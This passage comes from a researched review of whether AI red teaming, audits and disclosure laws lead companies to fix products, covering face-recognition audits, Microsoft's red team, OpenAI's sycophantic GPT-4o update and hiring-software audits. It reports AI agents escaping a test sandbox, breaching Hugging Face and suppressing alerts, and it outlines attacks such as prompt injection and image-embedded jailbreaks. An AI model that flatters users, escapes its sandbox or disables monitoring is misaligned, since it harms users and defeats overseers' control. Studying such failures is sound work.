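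Twenty of the 22 participants treated red teaming as a search through a vast number of prompts. They valued attack success rate, coverage and variety, and seldom asked who would use the model or who might be harmed. Nineteen tested only single prompts, although some acknowledged that a long conversation may draw out an answer that a direct request would not. All had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming.

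Ten participants reused existing collections of prompts, and so adopted the creators' ideas of harm. One used mostly requests for help with illegal acts, considering them more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another removed 100 prompts about copyright from a well-known collection because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them. These choices are reasonable, but they affect the score, so two teams that report results on the same test may have measured different things.

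Even a clear rule can be hard to apply. A researcher working abroad was unsure whether to count questions about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law differed between the two countries. Others had to decide whether a chatbot had failed if it gave instructions for a bomb that would not work. Someone who counts every such reply as a failure will rate the same model as less safe than someone who counts only usable instructions.

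These judgements can lead a company to fix the wrong problems even when it follows its own procedures. If its red team borrows a collection with many crude requests for illegal help and few conversations with distressed teenagers, training on the results will mainly improve the model's response to crude requests. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend starting with particular users and situations, and involving people who know them well.

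### What people's accounts can establish

Interviews are useful for learning how something happens. Ethics staff and red teamers describe what happens when a manager objects, which the experiment with engineers by Cowgill and colleagues did not include. One reliable account of managers halting a test shows that this can happen, and it may explain why an otherwise effective tool has no effect in some companies.

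Practitioners' accounts cannot measure how much a toolkit or red team changes outcomes. A developer may believe that a checklist led to a fix, but cannot observe what the team would have done without it. People may also remember a dramatic conflict more clearly than a routine repair. People who run an ethics programme have a reason to describe it as useful, and those who have just lost that job may judge the programme too harshly.

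The number of papers that mention an obstacle does not by itself show how many practitioners have met it. The interview studies in the review by Deng and colleagues had 27 participants on average. Suppose that only 5% of practitioners had ever met a certain obstacle, that researchers chose participants at random, and that they reported anything at least one person mentioned. The chance that a study of 27 people would include the obstacle is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. About 120 of 161 studies would then report it, which is roughly the number that describe weak support from companies. The true share of practitioners who lack support is almost certainly much higher than 5%, because many of the studies describe the problem as widespread.

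Participants are rarely a random sample, and the way researchers find them can bias the results in either direction:

| Study | How people came to take part | Could make the practice look better | Could make it look worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahlawat and colleagues | Job titles on LinkedIn, online ethics groups and personal contacts | Companies with no ethics staff are missing | Lawyers, who can stop a release, are missing |
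| Ren and colleagues | Social networks and referrals | People who fear their employer may refuse | People with a grievance may be keener to talk |
| *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* | Personal contacts and referrals | All had already met fairness problems at work | None had used a toolkit before |

Researchers often cannot tell which bias is stronger, but they can report who declined. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 people from industry, and three agreed (19%). Of the other 60 people they invited, 19 agreed (32%). Industry practitioners may have been busier, or their employers may have discouraged them from talking. If employers with something to hide are more likely to discourage participation, interviews will miss some of the worst cases.

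Surveys can reach more people, but many of those people don't answer every question. In the survey about fairness toolkits, 71 people started and 24 answered the question about looking for the fastest solution, of whom 14 (58%) agreed. Among all 71, the share would be between 20%, if none of the other 47 would have agreed, and 86%, if all of them would have. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but the responses don't show where. The survey also provides no information about people who never opened it.

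Researchers could learn more from interviews by asking about specific decisions instead of general impressions. They might ask an ethics specialist, a product manager and a lawyer at the same company to describe separately the last serious problem found before a launch: who learned of it, when, what each of them wanted to do, and what the company released. If their accounts differ, dated test reports and records of product changes could help settle what happened. Deng and colleagues also call for studies that follow teams over long periods, which would show whether a fix agreed in one meeting was still in place a year later.

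## What happened to products after testing and release

Outsiders can sometimes check a fix by testing a product and testing it again after an update, without relying on anyone's memory. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) did this with commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. A year earlier, researchers had publicly reported errors in some of the companies' software but had not tested the others'. That difference makes the study the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether testing changes products.

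### Companies named in a public audit

The earlier test was Gender Shades, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. In May 2017 they tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of members of parliament. Women made up 44.6% of the faces and darker-skinned people 46.4%, whereas darker-skinned people made up only about 5% of some standard test sets. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

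The researchers followed a procedure that security experts use to disclose software flaws. They sent the companies their results in December 2017, gave them time to respond, and named them publicly in February 2018, when *The New York Times* covered the story. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190.

In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the new versions. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company, which the first audit had not included. The table shows the difference between each product's error rates for the groups it classified worst and best.

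| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |

The named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and their products also became more accurate overall. Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%, though neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

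The main weakness is that nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they cannot tell how fast those two companies were improving. The publicity could explain all of the 17.7-point fall in IBM's gap if Amazon's gap had been 31.4 all along, but it would explain none of it if Amazon's gap had fallen by the same amount, from 49.1 to 31.4.

Two other pieces of evidence make it more likely that the audit mattered. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and Amazon improved after researchers named it too. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested three companies in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. Amazon's gap was 0.5 points and Microsoft's was 0.25, while Clarifai, which had never faced a public audit, had a gap of 19.1. Amazon's 0.5 is not directly comparable with its earlier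 31.4 because the photographs were different, but Clarifai's result shows that the new ones were hard enough to reveal a bias.

The comparison is also limited because it covers only five companies, which the researchers did not choose at random. They picked Kairos because it had already spoken publicly about the first audit, so the publicity probably influenced Kairos too, which would make the audit's effect look smaller. The error rates also leave out photographs in which the software found no face, so a product that often failed to detect dark-skinned faces could appear more accurate than it was.

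The size of IBM's improvement depends on which answers are counted. IBM's own version of the test counted only answers in which its software was more than 99% confident, and gave an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%. A customer who used every answer would get an error rate closer to 17.0%.

Companies could also have tuned their products to the test. Raji and Buolamwini had not shared the photographs before the second audit, but the original paper contained enough information to reassemble the set. The photographs later became available, and *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) warns that companies may since have trained their products on them, so a good score on them is now much weaker evidence than it was in 2018.

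### Improvement only where auditors had looked

Raji and colleagues also tested the products' age estimates, which the earlier audits had not covered. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within eight years of the true age. The accuracy gap between the best and worst groups was 29.5 percentage points for Microsoft and 29.1 for Amazon, and both did worst on darker-skinned women. The two companies had nearly eliminated the bias that researchers had publicised, but a large bias remained in another feature of the same products.

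Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test. Estimating age is also harder than classifying gender, which leaves more room for a gap. But difficulty cannot fully explain the gap, because Clarifai was slightly less accurate than Amazon on age yet had a gap of only 11.2 points.

A more accurate product may not benefit the people whose faces it analyses. Raji and colleagues argue that classifying people as male or female can harm transgender people even when the software works as intended. Collecting more varied photographs can also cause harm, as when IBM built a more diverse data set from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr without the consent of the people in them. Police forces may also use face recognition more as it becomes more accurate.

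In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to US police until there was a federal law. These decisions probably affected people more than the software updates did. But they came during nationwide protests over racial justice, so the audits were only part of the cause.

The study is also stronger evidence that publicity changes products than that toolkits do. A developer with a fairness library and a suitable set of photographs could have calculated the same gaps before release. Whether or not anyone at the three companies did, they released products with gaps of 20 points or more, then closed or narrowed those gaps within months of hearing from outsiders who intended to publish.

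### Microsoft's red team and 100 products

Internal red teams mostly work without that publicity. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is an account of Microsoft's AI red team by people in or close to it. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team ran more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, from bare models to applications built on them.

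The team starts with a possible harm and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. For each attack, it records the system, the kind of person the testers imitate, the steps they take, the weakness they exploit and the likely impact. For example, a scammer might use prompt injection to make an email assistant show its user a link to malicious software. This exploits the trouble language models have distinguishing their user's instructions from other text they process. The testers also imitate ordinary users, because a product can do harm even when nobody is attacking it.

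Several of the eight lessons concern where to look for failures and how to judge them:

- Simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. One model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the same instructions appeared as text on an image.
- Testing the model alone misses faults in the product around it. In one operation, the team used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions, planted hidden instructions that made the model write a script using them, and then ran the script to extract private user data.
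- Only specialists can reliably judge an answer about medicine or weapons.
- Harmful replies are harder to reproduce, explain and agree on than security flaws.

The red team finds problems, and product teams are responsible for fixing them. Only one of the paper's five case studies describes a repair. A video-processing application used an outdated component, which let an attacker gain access to internal resources by uploading a specially made file. The product team installed a secure version of the component and cut it off from the network.

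The other four cases describe what the team found but not what happened afterward. They concern the image attack, an automated telephone scam, a chatbot's replies to people in distress, and gender stereotypes in generated pictures of bosses and secretaries. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not say how many problems the team found, what share of them product teams fixed, or how many launches changed. They mention that Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through repeated rounds of attack and repair, but do not report the results.

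The repaired fault was a conventional security flaw, which probably made it easier to fix. Its cause was clear, a safer version of the component already existed, and anyone could check that the team had installed it. No such replacement exists for a model that usually draws secretaries as women. The product team would have to decide what mix of pictures is fair, retrain or filter the model, and generate many more pictures to see whether the change worked. A red team may therefore have more influence over familiar security problems than over social harms, even if it is equally good at finding both.

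### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a single decision much more fully. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

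During training, OpenAI had added a reward for replies like those that users had given a thumbs-up. People often prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes this reward, along with several other changes, weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

The update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users liked it in a trial before the full release. OpenAI also had experienced model designers talk to it at length. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but their clearest concerns were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the launch process measured it.

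OpenAI considered holding the update back because the designers were uneasy about it, but released it because users had responded positively. It now calls this "the wrong call". The designers had done informal checks rather than the formal red teaming that OpenAI used for its most advanced models and for risky new features. But their warning did reach people with the authority to act, who gave more weight to the users' response, and a red team's finding can be overridden in the same way.

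The user trial was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then tested it partly by measuring that approval. A user may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encourages them to resign in anger. The update would therefore have done well in the trial whether it had made the model more helpful or merely more flattering.

By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring led to a fix within days, but only after the update had reached ChatGPT's users.

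OpenAI also promised to change how it approves releases. Problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. The company would also add tests for sycophancy, sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first, and publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

OpenAI changed its approval process, but better evidence would be a later update that it held back because its testers were uneasy. The account of these changes was published a week after the release, too early to include such a case. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot by November 2026. The states allege, among other things, that ChatGPT feigns agreement and compassion and encourages paranoia.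 OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model. The suits do not show that the new approval process failed, since they may concern conversations from before the change.

Whether the designers should have had a veto depends on how often they are uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. Suppose they have doubts about ten updates, four of which would do harm. A veto would prevent four harmful releases and delay six good ones, so it would be worthwhile if one harmful release is worse than 1.5 unnecessary delays. OpenAI's account describes one warning that proved right but gives no count of earlier warnings that proved wrong.

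### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from their isolated environment during an OpenAI test and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was measuring how well several models, including unreleased ones, could exploit software flaws, and had given them fewer safeguards than its public products have. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer data sets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

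OpenAI had received warnings. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that in late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, OpenAI's security team blocked one route and rebuilt the affected system, without realising how important the messages were. The agents found a new way out on the day the rebuilt system came into use.

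After the break-in, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and paused part of the training of its latest models intended for release. At the end of August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. In October, outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company widened that monitoring.

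One new rule addresses the mistake of 27 June. When the most serious kind of alert sounds, the people on call must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Previously, they needed a reason to pause. The new rule makes sense when a pause is much cheaper than a break-in. If a pause costs $50,000 and a break-in costs $10 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real emergency exceeds 0.5%, so even an engineer who is 95% sure that an alert is harmless should pause.

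OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had used the incident to improve its detection of such behaviour, so the result resembles a retest with known attacks. In another test that OpenAI designed afterwards, the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT made the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI had therefore already built an effective safeguard for customers but had not applied it to its own evaluations.

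Legal action began within weeks. In August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI, and the Iowa Attorney General announced that a coalition of states was demanding more transparency from the company. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state wants a court to order changes, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

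The case may affect how openly companies report what their tests find. Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, so a company's lawyers could conclude that publishing such findings is legally risky. But the state also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. If California wins on that point, withholding findings could become a greater legal risk than publishing them.

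### Work that companies stopped or delayed

Companies sometimes delay work on their models because of problems they find in them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably pursue the goals OpenAI intended. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter that OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, for two weeks.

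OpenAI's pause is the best-documented case of its kind because the company's own account and Altman's interview agree, and because OpenAI reports a significant cost and significant research delays, though it doesn't quantify them. The pause came after agents had broken into another company, not as a result of routine testing, and OpenAI was under heavy public and legal pressure at the time. The case therefore doesn't show how the company would respond to an equally serious finding that only its own staff knew about.

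OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model that its employees were using so that it could test the model further, according to employees' comments in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. One employee pointed out that staff liked the system and that losing it slowed their work. Withdrawing an internal tool is still easier than cancelling a product that customers are waiting for, because it does not directly reduce sales.

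Amazon trained a model on its past hiring decisions to score job applications, but dropped the project after finding that the model marked down women, including people who mentioned activities such as coaching a women's football league. If Amazon had sold the model or relied on it, many qualified women might have lost the chance of a job without ever knowing it. The public learned of the project only because journalists reported it.

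### Successes that nobody sees

A fault that a company fixes before release usually leaves no trace outside the company. Suppose one company's products contain 100 serious faults and its red team gets 90 of them fixed, while another company's products contain ten and its red team gets none fixed. Both companies release products with ten serious faults, so counting public failures would not distinguish the effective red team from the ineffective one.

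The public cases are also unrepresentative. A chatbot that flatters hundreds of millions of people makes news, but an update that goes well because someone adjusted it in time does not. OpenAI appears in so many of the cases partly because it has published long accounts of its failures. A company that publishes nothing may have a worse record without appearing in any.

Better detection can make a safer company look more dangerous. The number of incidents that the public hears about is the product of three things:

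publicly known incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose a company has 200 incidents in one year, detects 10% of them and discloses everything it detects. The public hears of 20. The next year it improves its models and its monitoring, so that it has 120 incidents and detects 50% of them. The public now hears of 60, three times as many, although the actual number of incidents has fallen by 40%.

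Bullwinkel and colleagues report seeing harmful content more often as Microsoft built AI into more applications, but they also invested heavily in finding it over the same period. Their observation therefore cannot show whether a typical application became more or less harmful. Growth in use also makes incident counts hard to interpret. If incidents double while the number of conversations triples, the rate of incidents per conversation falls by a third.

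Differences in disclosure can distort comparisons just as much. If California's figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed at most about a third of the incidents it knew of. A competitor that had 40 incidents, about half as many as OpenAI, and disclosed them all would have appeared worse.

Companies can estimate what they are missing. One way is to plant known problems and count how many the monitors catch, much as Anthropic did when it trained models to act as saboteurs. Another is to have two teams search the same records independently. If one team finds 60 incidents, the other finds 40, and 20 appear on both lists, the second team has found a third of the first team's incidents. If it found a third of all incidents, the total is about 120:

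60 × 40 / 20 = 120

The two teams together have found 80 different incidents, which leaves about 40 that neither has seen. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious incidents, which inflates the overlap.

Estimating how much harm a red team has prevented is harder, because it requires a version of the product without the fix. Raji and Buolamwini could measure an improvement only because the faulty software had already been on sale and outsiders had tested it. A company could let independent testers measure the effect of repairs made before launch by keeping the unrepaired model for them to compare with the new one. It would also need to record, before the repair, how many users the fault was likely to affect and how badly, since nobody can make that prediction fairly afterwards.

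## What public records show about disclosure and compliance

Companies seldom let outsiders compare a model before and after a fix, so most outside checks rely on what companies publish, such as system cards, audit reports and statements about their promises. If companies test mainly for show, those records should contain many mentions of testing but few details of what the testers found and what the company then fixed. Several groups of researchers have looked for those details.

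### Six red-teaming exercises and 104 papers

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, asked whether red teaming was a "silver bullet" or "security theater". They studied six publicly documented exercises: the tests of Bing Chat (Microsoft), GPT-4 (OpenAI), Gopher (DeepMind), Claude 1 and Claude 2 (both Anthropic), and the public exercise at DEF CON in 2023. They also reviewed 104 research papers and comments sent to the US standards agency by companies and others.

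The six exercises differed in almost every respect:

| Feature | How the exercises differed |
|---|---|
| Aim | From specific national security risks to any "harmful" behaviour |
| Rounds | One round in four cases; repeated rounds, guided by earlier results, in two |
| Testers | Hand-picked experts, crowds of paid workers or conference visitors, or language models |
| Time | About 30 to 50 minutes per task for crowds; six or seven months before release in two other cases |
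| Published failures | Specific examples in three cases, including one complete set of attacks |

These choices affected what the testers found. Some crowdworkers with little time kept producing the easiest kinds of failure, which left more complex attacks untested. Experts had more time and explored their chosen risks in more detail, but someone had to decide which experts to invite.

The research papers varied just as much. Of these, 42 used AI to help with the testing, 20 relied on people alone, 28 targeted a particular weak point, such as poor support for a language, and 14 used software that kept altering a prompt until the model failed. Two thirds of the papers dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with harms that Feffer and colleagues consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private information. They argue that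 the emphasis on disputed harms diverts effort from clearer ones and encourages models to refuse harmless requests. Their division is debatable, though, because it treats bomb-making instructions as a harm that depends on context.

Feffer and colleagues base their charge of theatre mainly on what happened after the tests. All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The public accounts often omitted what the company had fixed, so readers could not tell whether the fixes were sufficient. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company reassures the public by saying that it tested and discloses nothing more. They add that conflicts of interest may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team that would recommend it usually has no power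 to block the release.

Developers' public responses to the research papers were also weak, and most of the reported vulnerabilities persisted. One exception was OpenAI's response to a paper showing how to make ChatGPT reveal its training data. The researchers told OpenAI about the attack 90 days before they published, but only after publication did the company make the attack less likely to work and ban it in its terms of use.

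Feffer and colleagues found no case of a company withholding a model, but their method could have missed some. They searched for reports and news stories, and a company that abandons a model after testing it has little reason to publish an account. OpenAI has since paused training and withdrawn an internal model because of problems it found, though the pause followed the Hugging Face incident.

In every case Feffer and colleagues studied, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They accept that companies may use it effectively in private, but they object to presenting it as the answer to every safety concern when nobody has agreed what it involves. Even companies with experience of red teaming asked the standards agency for clearer guidance.

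They recommend that every public report cover at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what the company did about the findings, and what other tests it ran. Recent system cards include some of this information, and OpenAI has published the computing time used for some of its tests.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The first commitment was to red-team major new models, using both company staff and independent experts. The agreement included no penalties and no way to monitor compliance.

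Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies on them. They counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

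The average for red teaming was only 35%. The table lists the three items in that average and a fourth about the people who might act on the results.

| Item | Companies with enough public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Internal red teaming | 7 |
| External red teaming | 8 |
| Red teaming of all the risks named in the commitment | 2 (Anthropic and OpenAI) |
| A trust and safety team with adequate resources or authority | 2 (Google and Inflection) |

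Anthropic and OpenAI therefore got full marks for red teaming without publishing enough to show that their trust and safety teams had the resources or authority to address what testers found. The interviews with ethics staff suggest that many findings are not acted on because teams lack one or the other.

A company that scored zero may still have done testing. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and some have good reasons to keep security information secret. The commitments also applied only to models more powerful than existing ones, which some of the companies may never have built. Scores also depended on the criteria used. IBM, for example, got a point for reporting adversarial tests but none for red teaming. Microsoft's long account of its red team's work on 100 products came out in 2025, too late to count.

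A missing document is stronger evidence that a company skipped the work when most companies that do the work publish evidence of it. For example, if 80 of 100 companies red-teamed their models and 60% of those published evidence, 32 of the 52 companies without published evidence (62%) would have done the work. If 95% of the companies that red-teamed published evidence, only four of the 24 without it (17%) would have done the work. A rule that requires publication therefore makes a missing document more informative, provided that most companies obey it.

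The scores can also overstate companies' compliance. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they made no models that produce either. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other companies 41%, but this gap may partly reflect how much each group publishes. The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything, since some companies would have red-teamed their models anyway.

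### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use some kinds of hiring software to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. For each sex and race, the auditor reports an impact ratio, which compares selection rates in the same way as the disparate impact measure in fairness toolkits. US regulators generally suspect discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8.

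The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require the employer to fix anything. An employer whose software selects women at 0.4 times the rate of men can comply by publishing that figure, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for employers' audits and notices to applicants as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer in October and November 2023. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask about documents the search had missed. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

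The researchers call a missing audit "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether the employer broke the law. The employer may use no such software, may not have heard of the law, may have hidden the audit deep in its website, or may have decided that the law doesn't apply. The city's rules cover software only if an employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same product and have different duties. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

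One employer said it had refrained from using its software for jobs in New York to comply. This changes how the company treats applicants, but it is an improvement only if the human process is less biased than the software.

The published audits contain few worrying results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because a rejected applicant could use them in court. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. *Null Compliance* cites interviews in which auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

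An example with invented figures shows how misleading the published results could be. Auditors examine 100 hiring tools, and half have a ratio below 0.8. Employers publish 45 of the 50 good results and one of the 50 bad ones. The public then sees 46 audits, 98% of them favourable, although half of the 100 tools failed.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 116 they found covered about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. Some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which erased the record needed to tell whether a tool had improved.

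The audits also had technical weaknesses. When software gives applicants a score, the law requires the auditor to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but the ten highest scorers are all men. The impact ratio, which is one group's share divided by the other's, is 1, indicating no disparity. Yet an employer that interviews only the top ten will interview no women.

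Missing demographic data can also hide a disparity. If software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. But if it also selects ten of 40 applicants whose sex nobody recorded, and all 40 are women, the true ratio is 0.79. Gerchick and colleagues found that counting applicants with missing data could often bring a tool's ratio below the 0.8 threshold.

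Weak enforcement makes the official record even less informative. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The department examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department has agreed to most of the state's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

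New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires research into how automated employment tools affect employees.

### The public red team at DEF CON

Public testing could avoid some of these problems, because the company does not choose every tester. In August 2023, 2,244 people attacked eight language models at DEF CON in Las Vegas. The White House had to help persuade the companies to take part, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. Over two and a half days, participants held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, including misinformation, bias and computer security. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) contains the organisers' summary.

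The most successful attacks resembled ordinary use. Participants asked a model to play a role or write a story, or posed as experts. One got a model to say that the US constitution includes a "right to violence" by repeatedly claiming to be a historian. The organisers concluded that ordinary users could accidentally get false answers in the same way, because people naturally tell chatbots about their beliefs and preferences.

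The results show much less about individual companies. The organisers did not label the conversations by company, and one organiser, Sven Cattell, called their agreements with the companies "more constraining than I'd like". The models were not equivalent either, because some companies supplied research versions with little safety training and others supplied products with extra safeguards.

The organisers' summary does not mention any repairs. The companies may have used the conversations to improve their models, but outsiders cannot tell whose model failed, so they cannot try the same attack on it a year later. Gender Shades, by contrast, named each company, which put pressure on it to improve. The companies might not have attended without anonymity, but anonymity removed most of that pressure.

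The organisers of the 2024 event tried a different arrangement with a single named model, OLMo. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes a panel from the model's safety programme that judged the reported flaws, decided whether to change the model's documentation and paid participants who showed that a flaw needed public disclosure. Outsiders could therefore trace a finding to a decision, even if the decision changed only the documentation.

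Later contests have been much larger but have also kept the models anonymous. In a 2025 contest with the UK's AI Security Institute, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 unnamed models. Companies can still reuse the attacks, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra.

For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They conclude that such events teach people how AI fails, but that the public can judge only finished systems and cannot influence what companies build. For instance, a participant at DEF CON could show that a chatbot gave false legal advice, but had no say in whether a company should offer legal advice by chatbot.

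### What the law requires in late 2026

Red teaming is now a legal duty for some companies. The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this category. Developers of these models must carry out and document adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Singh and colleagues note that the Act also requires them to disclose their testing measures, but this disclosure goes to regulators, not the public.

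These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that breach them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to set a limit on acceptable risk in advance, to release a model only if its risks stay within that limit, and to send the Commission a report on the model. They also agree to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find suitable evaluators. They need to publish only summaries, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risks.

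California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

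| Law | What the company must test | What it must fix | What it must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Covered hiring software, for gaps by sex and race | Nothing | A summary of the audit |
| EU AI Act | Models with systemic risk, using adversarial tests | Systemic risks | No adversarial test results; regulators can demand the records |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, by methods the company chooses | Whatever its own framework promises | Its framework and summaries of its risk assessments |

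SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published policy, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This directly addresses the gap between what companies' policies say and what they do. But the company writes the policy, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The European code has a similar weakness because companies propose their own limits on acceptable risk, although the Commission can challenge them.

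SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but defines these narrowly. For example, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although some cases of a model deceiving its developer count separately. A company could therefore have many incidents in testing without having to report them.

New York's experience suggests that regulators will also need enough expertise to recognise a poor report when they receive one.

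### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors can check a company's claims more thoroughly if they can see what it leaves out of its public reports. Anthropic began publishing reviews by assessors with this access in a 2025 trial. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own harmful actions. Anthropic released the report with reviews by its own staff and by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

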